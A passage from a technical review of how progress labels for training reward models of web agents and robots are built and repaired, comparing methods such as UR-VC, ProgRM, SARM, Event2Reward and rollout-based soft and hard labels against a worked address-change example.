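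More runs along these two routes would not fix the ranking. In the longer run, the visit to the wrong order falls midway between the two visits to the orders page, so its label, 0.25, equals the average of their labels. Each direct run adds a label of 0.20 for the orders page and none for the wrong order, so the orders page's average label stays below 0.25 as long as the data contain any direct runs. More generally, a state that occurs only in the middle of a detour gets a timestamp from the middle of the detour, and that timestamp does not show that the state is worse than the ones before it.

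Including the failures as zeros would correct the ranking in this case. It multiplies each average by the page's chance of success, which gives about 0.13 for the orders page and 0.11 for the wrong order. The ranking is correct only because the calculation now includes outcomes, and the numbers now mix success and position, as the previous section described.

The reply is right about one kind of error and wrong about another. Write the label of state $s$ in run $e$ as

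$$y_e(s) = p(s) + b(s) + \varepsilon_e(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the true fraction completed, $b(s)$ is an error that all runs share and $\varepsilon_e(s)$ is random timing noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the noise is independent between runs, the average over $n$ runs has an expected squared error of

$$b(s)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Only the second term, the noise, shrinks with more data. If the labels of the flattened shirt are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, their standard deviation is 0.17, and their average over 100 independent runs has a standard error of 0.017.

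More runs from the same policy don't correct the credit given to a useless step that the agent takes every time. Suppose an agent opens a promotional page on its way to the orders in every run and otherwise takes the direct route. Every run has six steps, and opening the promotional page always gets $1/6$. Averaging the labels across runs doesn't change this value, so the model learns to count opening the page as a sixth of the task.

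Several benchmarks suggest that agents often waste steps habitually. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of web agents, found that OpenAI's Operator took on average 2.6 times as many steps as a human reference on the tasks it completed, while other agents took about as many as the human. The study attributes the difference to Operator's strategy of exploring a site extensively, while the others commit to a path. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) tested 16 computer-use agents and found that the leading agents' runs were 2.7 to 4.3 times longer than necessary.

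Agents with high success rates can still waste steps. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual interface components, Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.2% of tasks in one configuration but finished only 56.1% within the number of steps a human took. The comparison favors the agent, because one of its steps could include up to four actions. None of these studies reports whether the same useless step recurs at the same point in every run, as a fixed error in the labels would require. They do show that the amount of waste depends partly on the agent, not just on bad luck in particular runs.

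Averaging also gives wrong estimates when the same observation can occur at two stages of a task. Wang, Niu and colleagues point out that a model trained with squared error may predict a value between the two stages that fits neither. A robot that must flip a parcel and later return its arms to the starting pose might see nearly the same scene at progress values of 0.1 and 0.9. The average, 0.5, would describe a parcel mid-flip.

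### UR-VC: averaging before training

*UR-VC* applies the averaging argument to the labels, before any model is trained on them. Zhao and colleagues treat each time label as the true progress plus a timing error specific to its episode (one recorded run). If the same state appears in many episodes, the average of its time labels should be closer to its true progress than any single label.

The procedure has four steps:

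1. An existing image model, SigLIP-2, converts each video frame into a vector, so that frames with similar content have similar vectors.
2. For a given frame, the method searches every *other* episode for the most similar frame whose time label is within 0.3 of the original label.
3. It drops matches with a cosine similarity below 0.90.
4. It replaces the original label with the average label of the remaining matches, or leaves it alone if there are none.

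Each episode contributes at most one match because neighbouring frames of a video share the same timing error, so averaging them would do little to reduce it. The method needs no human labels or additional training.

Zhao and colleagues tested this label correction on 150 recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding garments. For 98% of frames, they found a sufficiently similar frame in another episode. In the examples they inspected, the matched frames showed the same stage of folding even when the garments had different colours. The corrected labels had a correlation of 0.98 with the original ones, which is unsurprising because the correction can't move any label by more than 0.3.

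They then looked for setbacks. A linear label always rises by 0.05 over 5% of an episode, about 1.7 seconds. The corrected label fell by more than 0.02 over the same interval for 13.4% of frames. In one episode they show, the label falls as a slipping grasp puts wrinkles back into the cloth.

The 13.4% is the method's own estimate, and nobody checked the flagged frames against human judgements of progress. Some of the falls may be noise. Increasing the pool from 50 episodes to about 10,000 made the corrected curves roughly a third less jagged, which suggests that part of the movement in smaller pools comes from having few matches. The method may also miss setbacks. A wrinkled shirt halfway through an episode looks like a shirt at the start, but the limit of 0.3 keeps the earliest frames out of its average.

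The same limit restricts how well the method can correct large timing errors. If a flattened shirt gets 0.2 in one run and 0.8 in another, the method can never match the two frames. In the address change, averaging across runs would leave the wrong order's page at 0.25, because only the long run includes that page. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that averaging cannot correct systematic matching errors, such as matches between similar-looking frames from different stages.

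A test on a real robot used the change in the corrected label after each frame to mark the top 20% of frames as good. The training prompt for those frames included the words "advantage: positive", and the robot was given the same words during deployment. The training data were 5,700 ordinary demonstrations and 1,795 demonstrations of recovering from a messy state. The comparison policy used the same data and architecture but no advantage labels.

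The policy trained with corrected labels succeeded in 142 of 180 trials (78.9%), against 131 of 180 (72.8%) for the comparison policy. It did better on five of the six table surfaces, but 8 of the 11 additional successes came on one of them, a light-yellow tablecloth. Zhao and colleagues fairly call the result a positive trend. A standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.18, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +15 percentage points. Even these figures assume 180 independent trials per policy, although each policy folded the same garments repeatedly and the researchers trained only one policy for each condition.

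Comparing the *UR-VC* policy with one trained without advantage labels also doesn't show whether the correction itself helps, because the second policy lacks both the correction and any marking of good frames. Isolating the correction would require a third policy, trained with markings from the raw time labels. Those markings would select the frames of the shortest episodes, by the derivation at the start of this section, so this policy would be an interesting baseline to beat.

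### Models that can count steps

The averages so far assumed a model that gets only the current page or frame, but many models for agents get more. *ProgRM* gives its model the latest screen and the complete list of earlier actions. This is sensible because a single screen often doesn't show what the agent has already done. With linear labels, however, the length of that list reveals $t$.

Consider such a model trained on the two successful address changes. After the first action, both runs have the same history, so the model predicts the average of 0.125 and 0.20, which is 0.163. After the agent opens the wrong order, the history exists only in the long run, and the prediction is 0.25. After it goes back, the prediction is 0.375. The two visits to the orders page no longer share an average, and both the mistake and its reversal earn positive credit again. With long histories, almost every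 run is unique after a few steps, so there is little left to average. (*ProgRM* avoids this particular trap by training on labels based on key steps.)

*Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* (2023) compared models that predict progress in videos with a baseline that only counts frames. On existing datasets, the models failed to extract useful information from the images alone. The researchers then built a dataset in which the images clearly showed progress and the videos ranged from 19 to 145 frames. Counting frames gave an average error of 12.9 percentage points on this dataset, and all the learned models did better. Models can evidently use visual content when it shows progress clearly and the frame count is a poor guide.

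Chen and colleagues attach position information only to the first frame of each input sequence, so that their model can't read off the absolute time. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) goes further and relies on the progress estimate differing from elapsed time. It trains a linear model on a robot policy's internal activations to predict normalised time, using only successful runs. When the robot gets stuck, the predicted progress falls behind the elapsed time, and the gap serves as an alarm. The linear label is useful here because it describes a normal run, but the alarm would never go off if the model had learned to track elapsed time instead.

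### A task that runs backwards

In *Rethink Before You Execute*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the images and the step number imply different amounts of progress. Their system includes a small progress monitor, trained on $t/T$, that determines when a robot should replan. The monitor's inputs include the current image, the planned actions, its own previous estimate and the step number.

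They took demonstrations of an easy task on which the monitor normally works, in which a robot fetches drinks, and appended a time-reversed copy to each, so that the robot appears to complete the task and then undo it. Every image occurs twice, at normalised times $\tau$ and $1-\tau$, and its two labels add up to 1. A model that used only the image would therefore do best by predicting 0.5 everywhere, but it could fit the labels almost perfectly if it counted steps instead.

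The monitor's predictions had no visible structure and did not correlate with the labels. Ye and colleagues conclude that time labels work only if the scene at each moment can be distinguished from the scene at every other moment, which rules out periodic and symmetric tasks. They also conclude that the monitor must rely on the observed scene, since counting steps would have succeeded.

The failure is good evidence that contradictory labels can ruin training, at least for this monitor on this task. It is weaker evidence that the monitor doesn't count steps. The step number was available and would have solved the problem, so the result shows that training failed to find that solution, but the monitor may still use time in other settings. In ordinary demonstrations, the image and the step number indicate the same progress, so a model could use both and its predictions wouldn't reveal it.

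Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee accurate labels. In the address change, the promotional page looks different from every other page, so a run that includes it meets the condition, yet the page still gets credit for a sixth of the task. The other tasks in the paper don't involve repetition, and the monitor was useful there. On the hardest real-robot task, packing hand cream, success rose from 50.0% to 63.3% over 30 trials.

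### Elapsed time as a shortcut

Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, measured how well elapsed time predicts progress in tasks with repeated actions, such as swinging a cube back and forth a given number of times and then pressing a button. Their predictor uses only the current time step. It estimates how many repetitions the robot has completed by looking up the most common count at that step in other demonstrations. The table compares its accuracy with that of always predicting the most common count overall.

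| Demonstrations | Number | Time only | Most common count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Swinging a cube, simulated | 100 | 0.802 | 0.423 |
| Picking up a cube, simulated | 100 | 0.890 | 0.467 |
| Handling dishes, real robot, three repetitions only | 86 | 0.933 | 0.366 |
| Three tasks from the same real-robot collection, all runs | 570 | 0.617 | 0.389 |

So time is a strong cue when demonstrations proceed at a steady pace and a weaker one when they include repeated grasps and varying numbers of objects. Zhang and An caution that the real-robot figures show only that the cue exists in the data, not that a policy trained on those data uses it or that a real robot fails because of it. The public recordings may also look more regular than the originals if someone trimmed the idle frames.

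To test in simulation whether policies use the cue, they took a released robot policy that remembers 32 frames sampled evenly over the episode, each with a timestamp, and made the robot pause twice for five seconds. Successes on the swinging task fell from 44 to 10 out of 50, mostly because the robot pressed the button too early. When they kept the frames from the same pauses out of its memory, the robot succeeded 47 times. Changing only the timestamps had similar effects on the picking task, with a faster clock leading to early presses and a slower one to extra repetitions.

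Removing the timestamps didn't solve the problem. A version trained without them dropped from 47 to 14 successes on the swinging task when the robot paused, because the frames from the pause still filled part of the memory and made it look as if more had happened. Removing timestamps may therefore not be enough to stop a progress model from counting time, since a history of evenly spaced frames also shows how much time has passed.

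These policies learned by imitating demonstrations and had no progress labels, so the experiments don't measure how often a model trained on $t/T$ takes the same shortcut. Training on $t/T$ encourages the shortcut more strongly, however, because elapsed time is the numerator of the target rather than only a hint about the next action.

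## Repairs to interpolated progress labels

Linear labels don't reflect what happened during a run, so repairing them requires other information. UR-VC, for example, uses similar frames from other recordings. The methods in this section use more specific information: which actions successful runs share, where each stage of a task begins, which of two runs went better, or when something went wrong.

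### Recipes from successful runs

*ProgRM* assumes that the steps a task needs are the ones that successful runs have in common. The method finds them with the *longest common subsequence* (LCS) of two runs, which is the longest list of actions that occurs in both in the same order, with or without other actions in between. The labelling works as follows:

1. Take all successful runs of one task and compute the similarity of each pair, which is the length of their LCS divided by the length of the shorter run. Put runs in the same group if every pair in the group has a similarity above 0.6.
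2. Within each group, take the LCS of two runs, then the LCS of that result and a third run, and so on. The actions that survive form the group's *recipe*.
3. For a run that needs labels, whether it succeeded or failed, choose the recipe of which it completes the largest share. The steps that match the recipe are its key steps.
4. Give a key step that matches position $\kappa$ in a recipe of length $|L|$ the label $\kappa/|L|$.
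5. Give every other step the label of the last key step before it.

Two clicks match only if they are identical. For typed text, a language model scores similarity from 0 to 1, so that small differences in wording don't prevent a match with a recipe. Two "do nothing" actions score 0.4, because waiting is sometimes necessary but usually isn't.

Suppose a trainer has the direct run and the eight-step run of the address change from the earlier sections. All five actions of the direct run occur in the same order in the longer run, so the similarity is 5/5 = 1 and the runs form one group. Their recipe is to open the orders page, open the right order, open the address form, type the address and save. The table shows the resulting labels for the eight-step run.

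| Step | Linear label | Recipe label | Change in recipe label | True change in value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Open the orders page | 0.125 | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.05 |
| 2. Open the wrong order | 0.250 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 3. Go back | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 4. Open the right order | 0.500 | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.15 |
| 5. Open and close the help page | 0.625 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Open the address form | 0.750 | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.10 |
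| 7. Type the address | 0.875 | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.10 |
| 8. Save | 1.000 | 1.0 | +0.2 | +0.10 |

*ProgRM* rewards each step with the change in predicted progress, so steps 2, 3 and 5 now get no reward. The orders page gets 0.2 on every visit in both runs, and the wrong order's page also gets 0.2 instead of a higher value.

The failed run matches four of the five recipe steps before the agent cancels the order. Its labels are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, whereas the linear rule gave it five zeros. The first four steps get the same credit as they do in the direct success.

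### What a recipe still assumes

The cancelled order keeps its label of 0.8, although the agent can no longer succeed. A recipe label changes only when the run reaches a later position in the recipe, so it can never fall. An agent rewarded for changes in the label misses the last 0.2 by cancelling the order, but it isn't penalized for destroying the progress it had made.

A model trained on such labels can still sometimes predict a fall in progress. *ProgRM* plots a successful run in which the agent goes back after a search and then recovers, and the predicted progress falls and then rises again. This is probably because the model's input includes the current screen, and the screen before the search usually had a lower label in other runs. This would not help with the cancelled order, which doesn't return the agent to a familiar earlier screen.

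The labels are also still interpolated linearly, but along the recipe instead of the run. Opening the orders page and opening the right order each earn 0.2, though the second step raises the chance of success three times as much as the first.

The method also treats whatever successful runs share as necessary. The promotional page that an agent opens in every run would therefore enter the recipe and keep its undeserved credit. A single successful run without the page would remove it, which is an improvement on averaging.

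The same sensitivity can remove useful steps from the recipe. Suppose one successful run follows a link in a confirmation email to the right order, then opens the form, types the address and saves. Three of its four actions also appear in the direct run, so the similarity is 0.75 and the two runs join the same group. The recipe shrinks to opening the form, typing the address and saving, so finding the right order, the most valuable step in the direct run, earns no credit.

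Later work on agents that operate graphical interfaces faces the same problem. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) also derives milestones from successful runs but revises them as the agent's strategies change. *StainFlow* (2026) objects that such milestones are unreliable early in training, when successes are few, and can miss shortcuts or a different order of actions. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) adds that fixed milestones overlook the actions that connect one checkpoint to the next. The language-model judge in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* doesn't depend on frequency, but developers then have to rely on its judgments, even if these are majority votes over several queries.

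### The phone-navigation test

*ProgRM* tests recipes on WikiHow, a benchmark of 577 tasks in a phone app for how-to articles. The benchmark provides milestones for each task, which *ProgRM* uses as the key steps in a second set of labels to compare with the recipes. Three agents started from the same imitation-trained model, which solved 84 of the benchmark's 150 test tasks, and then practised with different reward models.

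| Source of the reward | Test tasks solved | Average error at key steps | Failures scored as successes (share of all runs) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Milestone labels | 93 (62.00%) | 0.036 | 1.33% |
| Recipe labels | 89 (59.33%) | 0.126 | 7.33% |
| ORM | 88 (58.67%) | 0.171 | 22.00% |

Recipe labels therefore beat the ORM by one task. Even the five-task lead of milestone labels is only about 0.6 standard errors if the tasks are independent. The milestone agent reached 101 tasks with longer training, but the study does not report training the other two agents for as long.

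The reward models differ more clearly than the agents, but two details of the comparison favour the milestone labels. The true progress at key steps comes from the same milestones and also assumes equal gains between them, so the error of 0.036 measures how well the milestone-trained model reproduces its own kind of label. The ORM's error of 0.171 comes from comparing a forecast of success with a different quantity, the fraction of the task completed.

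The false-positive percentages are shares of all 150 runs. Among failed runs only, the ORM accepted 33 of 62, the recipe model 11 of 61 and the milestone model 2 of 57. The number of successes in each set equals the number of tasks solved by the agent trained with that reward model, so each model was apparently scoring its own agent's runs. Training had pushed those agents towards behaviour that their reward models scored highly, so the test was hard, but it used different runs for each model.

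When a task asked for a thumbs-up on an article, agents trained with the ORM or with recipe labels sometimes gave a thumbs-down, and their reward models could still give the result a high score. On tasks involving operations within an article, both agents did worse than the imitation-trained model they started from. *ProgRM* attributes the wrong actions partly to the misleading scores.

In the same study, the success rate fell from 62.00% to 54.00% when the reward was the change in progress over three steps instead of one. This may be because the longer window credits a step with progress made by earlier steps. In the address change example, the help page earns 0.2 over three steps because the window includes the click on the right order just before it.

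*ProgRM* reports no model trained on plain $t/T$ labels, in either the main experiments or the appendices, so its experiments can't show how much recipes improve on linear labels. The ORM is the only learned baseline for training, and it differs from the recipe model both in what it predicts and in how it treats useless steps.

### Stage labels

Chen and colleagues get their fixed points from people instead of from shared actions. For SARM, their reward model for folding T-shirts, annotators watched each video and marked the frames where each subtask began and ended. The label of a frame in subtask $k$ is

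$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \bar{\alpha}_k \tau_t,$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_k$ is the average share of a run that subtask $k$ takes up across the dataset, $P_{k-1}$ is the total of these shares for the earlier subtasks, and $\tau_t$ rises linearly from 0 to 1 within the subtask.

If the subtasks up to the end of flattening take half of the time on average, a shirt that has just been flattened gets 0.5 in every run, however long the flattening took. But within a subtask, the label still rises with elapsed time, so a slip halfway through flattening gets the same credit as the steps around it. Each subtask's share of the progress scale also depends on how long it takes on average, which needn't match how much it contributes to success.

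The T-shirt experiments come close to the comparison that *ProgRM* lacks. Chen and colleagues used reward models to weight 200 hours of demonstrations, so that stretches with larger predicted gains in progress had more influence on the policy. One reward model was SARM, and another used frame positions as labels. They also trained one policy on all demonstrations weighted equally and another only on demonstrations that finished within two minutes. They tested each policy in 12 trials per task.

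| Training data for the policy | Folded from flat | Folded from crumpled |
|---|---:|---:|
| All demonstrations, equal weight | 1 | 0 |
| Only those under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| Weighted by a model with time labels | 6 | 3 |
| Weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

Using raw linear rewards amounts to selecting short runs, which helped with the easier task but not with the harder one. SARM did best on both. The labels may not explain the whole gap, because the two reward models also differ in architecture. SARM predicts the stage first and then the progress within it.

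Stage labels require a separate annotation scheme for each task, and Chen and colleagues discarded any recording that didn't contain the full sequence of subtasks. *SARM2* (2026) tries to avoid annotating each new task by sorting segments into 22 classes of action that many tasks share.

### Reversed video

Labels based on recipes or stages never fall. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates falling labels by playing part of a successful video backwards. For example, it might keep the first 60 frames of a 100-frame demonstration and then add the last 20 of those frames in reverse order, so that the labels rise to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40. If the robot has just grasped a cup, the reversed frames look as though it is letting go.

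Using reversed video requires no annotation or recordings of failure. Zhang and colleagues had reward models rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 simulated tasks that were not in the training data. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.82 with reversed video and 0.56 without it. SARM also uses reversed frames, and without them it correctly classified 30 of 36 robot attempts instead of 35.

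Another test by Zhang and colleagues bears on whether models count steps. They normally mark only the first frame's position. When they marked every frame's position, the rank correlation between scores and time in new demonstrations rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but the correlation for ranking attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.71. They suspect that the model learned to predict rising progress regardless of the input.

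Some reversed sequences are physically impossible, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the model will never encounter them in use. Reversal also only revisits states from the original demonstration, which is a more serious limit. Reversing the direct address change from the form produces the right order's page at 0.4 and then the orders page at 0.2. These labels are sensible for an agent that presses the back button, but reversal never produces the wrong order or a cancelled one.

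### Comparisons between runs

Real failures contain those missing states, but it is hard to say how much progress each state represents. ROBOMETER (Liang and colleagues) avoids this problem by training a model to judge which of two runs better carries out an instruction. It keeps $t/T$ as the target for expert demonstrations and trains the same model on three kinds of pairs: runs of the same task with different outcomes, runs of different tasks, and forward videos with partly reversed ones. The correct answers follow from the recorded outcomes, the task descriptions and the reversal, so nobody has to supply new preferences. Each video in a pair has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

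The comparisons greatly improved the model's ranking of whole runs. On recordings from new scenes, Liang and colleagues measured how well this ranking agreed with the true order of failed, flawed and successful runs, on a scale from −1 to 1. The model scored 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with added preferences that excluded failed runs, and 0.64 when failed runs were included. The correlation between predicted progress and time in successful runs barely changed, at 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94 respectively.

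A preference still applies to a whole run. If the model learns that the direct address change is better than the run that ended in cancellation, the comparison doesn't identify the cancellation as the problem, because the worse run also includes typing the address. In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues note that comparisons are usually easier to collect than accurate scores but don't directly provide a number to use as a reward.

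### Marked stalls, drops and recoveries

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares moments within one run. If a cup slips from a robot's gripper, an annotator may not know whether progress is now 0.2 or 0.3, but it is clearly lower than just before the slip. Successful runs without such events get ordinary time labels, which fix the scale from 0 to 1. In runs with events, the moments around each event get no time labels, only constraints on whether progress rises or falls.

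There are four kinds of event. During a *stall*, the predicted progress should stay within 0.02 of a reference frame. After the last advance in a failed run, it shouldn't exceed the reference. After a loss that the robot never repairs, it should be at least 0.1 below the reference. For a loss that the robot does repair, the frames in between should score lower than both the state before the loss and the state after the recovery:

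$$\ell(t) = \big[\,p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\,\big]_+^2.$$

Here $p_t$ is the predicted progress during the loss, $p_a$ and $p_r$ are the predictions before the loss and after the recovery, and $m$ is a margin. The brackets with a plus sign set negative values to zero, so the penalty disappears once $p_t$ is low enough. The margin is the smaller of 0.1 and half the lower reference score.

In the address change, the direct run would supply the time labels, including 0.2 for the orders page. The visit to the wrong order is a loss followed by a recovery, and the orders page is the reference for both. To avoid a penalty, the model would have to score the wrong order at 0.1 or less. The help page is a stall, so its score would have to stay between 0.38 and 0.42.

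The cancellation is an unrepaired loss from a reference score of 0.8, and any score up to 0.7 would satisfy the constraint. The constraint corrects the direction of the change but barely limits its size. Nie and colleagues say that the margins are training settings, not measurements of how much progress was lost.

### Whether the relations help

The cleanest evidence comes from an ablation on four simulated tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for robot manipulation. Nie and colleagues trained several reward models from the same checkpoint, each with different supervision. They then trained a robot policy with each model, adding the change in predicted progress to the normal reward for success. The table gives the average success rate during training (the normalised area under the learning curve), along with two measurements of the reward models on held-out runs.

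| Supervision | Area under learning curve | Drops predicted correctly | Range of predictions within a run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time labels | 19.6% | 41.62% | 0.5928 |
| Time labels and whole-run preferences | 19.4% | 48.57% | 0.5676 |
| Relations only | 8.3% | 58.86% | 0.0021 |
| Time labels and relations | 36.7% | 54.47% | 0.5097 |

Adding relations nearly doubled the area. A control that sampled the same mixture of data but switched off the relation loss reached only 19.1%, so the gain doesn't come from the sampling. However, the results vary a lot between random seeds. On one task, the final success rate averaged 52.8% over five seeds with a standard deviation of 48.6 points, so some runs largely solved the task and others hardly solved it at all. Also, only the policy training was repeated across seeds, with one reward model for each kind of supervision.

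The preference model didn't help, even though it picked the successful run in 95.0% of held-out pairs, averaged over ten tasks. Its accuracy on whole runs evidently didn't give it better scores for individual moments. Liang and colleagues found that policies learned faster with preferences on two other LIBERO tasks. The two results don't quite contradict each other, because Liang and colleagues' pairs included reversed video, while those in the ablation were only successes and failures of the same task.

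The model trained only on relations had the highest share of correctly predicted drops but produced the worst policy. Its predictions within a run differed by only 0.0021 on average, so changes in them added almost nothing to the reward. The loss function helps explain this collapse. The penalties for drops push the later prediction down, but they never push up the reference it is compared with, because training holds that reference fixed. Most of the penalties also nearly vanish when predictions are close to zero. Nie and colleagues kept the multiplier on the extra reward fixed, so a much larger one might have recovered some of the signal.

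Even with both kinds of supervision, the model predicted a lower score after an unrepaired loss in only 54.47% of comparisons, about the same as random ordering. With time labels, which tend to make predictions rise whatever happens, it did so in 41.62%. The policies improved far more than one would expect from such low accuracy.

A larger experiment covers all 40 tasks in four LIBERO suites. The *sparse* reward is the success signal alone. Robo-Dopamine, another robot reward model, predicts differences in progress between states.

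| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse | 36.80% | 47.40% | 66.36% | 26.84% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.72% | 57.56% | 64.00% | 31.72% |
| Robometer | 34.04% | 60.56% | 56.44% | 40.88% |
| Event2Reward | 46.92% | 72.16% | 76.32% | 54.64% |

Event2Reward has the highest average in every suite. Robometer beats the sparse reward on two suites but falls below it on Spatial and Goal. The gap on Spatial is small compared with the variation between seeds, but the gap on Goal, at almost ten points, is not. A dense reward can therefore perform worse than a sparse one, even after adaptation to the benchmark.

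This table compares complete systems. Nie and colleagues adapted Event2Reward and Robometer on the same 200 runs per suite, but Event2Reward also used the event annotations for those runs, a newer base model and different pretraining data, so the ablation is better evidence of what the relations contribute.

### The price of the extra information

The repairs differ greatly in how much work they need and in who does it.

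| Method | Information added | Source and cost |
|---|---|---|
| *ProgRM*, recipes | Actions that successes share | The agent's own successes, or one written by hand if there are none |
| *ProgRM*, milestones | Steps that reach a sub-goal | An environment that already reports milestones |
| SARM | Boundaries between stages | People marked the stages in 700 T-shirt recordings |
| ReWiND | Artificial losses of progress | Reversed copies of existing videos, with no annotation |
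| Robometer | Which of two runs is better | Existing outcomes and instructions, with no new preference labels |
| Event2Reward | Direction of change at setbacks | People inspected about 100,000 recordings and annotated the 72,592 they kept |

Annotating events takes judgement as well as time. A language model and human annotators labelled the recordings independently, and they agreed on the main category for 87.56% of one collection of 8,146 recordings. Disputed cases went to another reviewer. Even among the 25,592 successful recordings in the final dataset, 30% contained at least one event, which is common enough to matter.

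Most of the benefit may not require annotation on that scale. On the ten tasks of LIBERO's Object suite, Nie and colleagues skipped the training stage that uses the large annotated collection but kept the adaptation to the target tasks, which includes event labels. Skipping that stage lowered average success only from 72.16% to 70.12%. With a fifth of the adaptation data, skipping it lowered success from 67.04% to 64.48%.

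On real robots, adaptation used five successful and five flawed runs per task, and a person took about one minute to mark the events in the flawed runs. After half an hour of practice on three precise insertion tasks, the robots succeeded in 60.0% of attempts with Event2Reward and 37.8% with Robometer, which had adapted to the same ten runs. Spending a minute marking setbacks in a new task seems worthwhile for a developer who already has a pretrained progress model, but nobody has yet tested this form of annotation on language-model agents.

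## Labels from fresh rollouts at each step

Every label in the previous sections comes from runs that have already finished. A trainer who can restart a task partway through can estimate the chance of success from a state more directly, by running an agent from that state to the end several times and counting how often it succeeds.

### Soft and hard labels

Each fresh attempt is a *rollout*, or continuation. To label step $t$ of a recorded run, the trainer does the following:

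1. Restore the environment to its state after step $t$, and give the agent the record of the run so far.
2. Let a policy finish the task $N$ times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
3. Count the successes, $K$.

The *soft label* is the fraction of attempts that succeeded. The *hard label* records only whether any attempt did:

$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{K}{N}, \qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } K = 0.\end{cases}$$

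In the address-change task with $N = 8$, hard labels identify the fatal mistake but almost always miss the recoverable one. The recoverable mistake, opening the wrong order, gets a soft label of 0.45 on average, which is the true value of that page. More than 99% of the time, its hard label is 1, and the same is true of every other step in the eight-step run. In the failed run, cancelling the order gets 0 under both rules because no continuation can succeed from there, while the four steps before it almost always get a hard label of 1.

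Researchers first used rollouts to train PRMs in mathematics, where restoring a state only requires copying the solution so far into a prompt. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) proposed using rollouts to build step-level training data without human labels. Reinforcement learning with the resulting reward model raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K's school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH's competition problems. Also using the reward model to select among several answers to each problem raised accuracy to 89.1% and 43.5%, respectively.

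### Early versions for agents

*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) applies rollouts to agents that shop online, query databases and do chores in a text game. The agent follows a successful run by GPT-4 up to some step, then chooses its own action. A fixed copy of the agent, trained only by imitation, continues the task to the end five times from GPT-4's action and five times from the agent's. If the agent's action scores lower in these rollouts by more than a set margin, and the agent's own attempt also ends with a lower final reward than GPT-4's run, the trainer uses GPT-4's continuation and the agent's as an example of better and worse behaviour.

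The margin matters because five rollouts give only a noisy estimate of an action's value. In the text game ALFWorld, the outcome is 0 or 1 and the margin was 0.5. If two actions both had a true value of 0.5, a given one would beat the other by more than the margin in about 5% of comparisons by chance. In the shopping benchmark WebShop, rewards are graded and the margin was only 0.01, so the comparison of final rewards probably did most of the filtering.

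After this training, Llama-2-7B earned an average reward of 69.4 out of 100 across the benchmarks. It earned 66.4 after a method that compared only whole runs, and 60.6 after imitation alone. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that used step scores directly as rewards, the average was 64.8, so step scores didn't guarantee an improvement over whole-run comparisons.

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury avoids restoring states by repeating whole runs of each task, so that some states recur. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, the label for action $a$ in state $s$ is the average outcome of the runs that contain that pair:

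$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{G}(s,a)} R(\tau),$$

where $\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ is the set of those runs and $R(\tau)$ is the outcome of run $\tau$. A state here is the full history of observations and actions, so two runs share a state only if they have been identical up to that point.

If the data contain only the three address-change runs, the click on the right order from the orders page gets 0.5, because the direct run succeeded and the other run that started this way ended in cancellation. The click on the wrong order gets 1, because the only run that includes it succeeded. With many more runs, the two labels would approach 0.70 and 0.45. But the right order's page after a detour would still count as a separate state, probably with far fewer runs.

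Choudhury also tried training on comparisons between actions from the same state, and found far fewer states with repeated visits than states overall. Many of the ordinary labels must therefore be copies of a single run's outcome. Even so, over three rounds, each with 10,000 runs from the latest policy, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from solving 64.9% of 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks to 73.9%, 85.8% and finally 88.1%. Choosing the best of 16 candidate actions at each turn raised the last figure to 91.0%.

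### How many rollouts are enough

The standard error of a soft label is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{N}},$$

where $V$ is the finishing policy's true chance of success. At a value of 0.5 with eight rollouts, this is 0.18, which is larger than any single-step change in the eight-step address change.

The orders page has a value of 0.55 and the right order's page has a value of 0.70. With eight rollouts from each, the orders page gets a soft label at least as high as the other page's 35% of the time. The advantage of the click from the first page to the second is the difference between their values, 0.15, but an estimate made by subtracting the two labels has a standard error of 0.24. Reducing the standard error to half the true difference takes about 80 rollouts from each page.

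This noise matters less in training data than in a search that relies on individual labels. A soft label is an unbiased estimate of the finishing policy's value, so a model trained on many similar states can average out the errors, as it can with the timing noise in linear progress labels.

Hard labels behave differently. The chance that a hard label is 1 is $1 - (1-V)^N$, which rises with the number of rollouts:

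| Value of the state | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02 | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 0.10 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.45 | 99% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

A state from which the policy fails nine times out of ten gets a positive hard label 81% of the time with 16 rollouts, because one success is enough. Extra rollouts make the soft label more precise, but they make the hard label more likely to be positive. In the limit, the hard label is 1 for any state from which the policy can succeed, so hard labels from 8 rollouts are not quite comparable to hard labels from 64.

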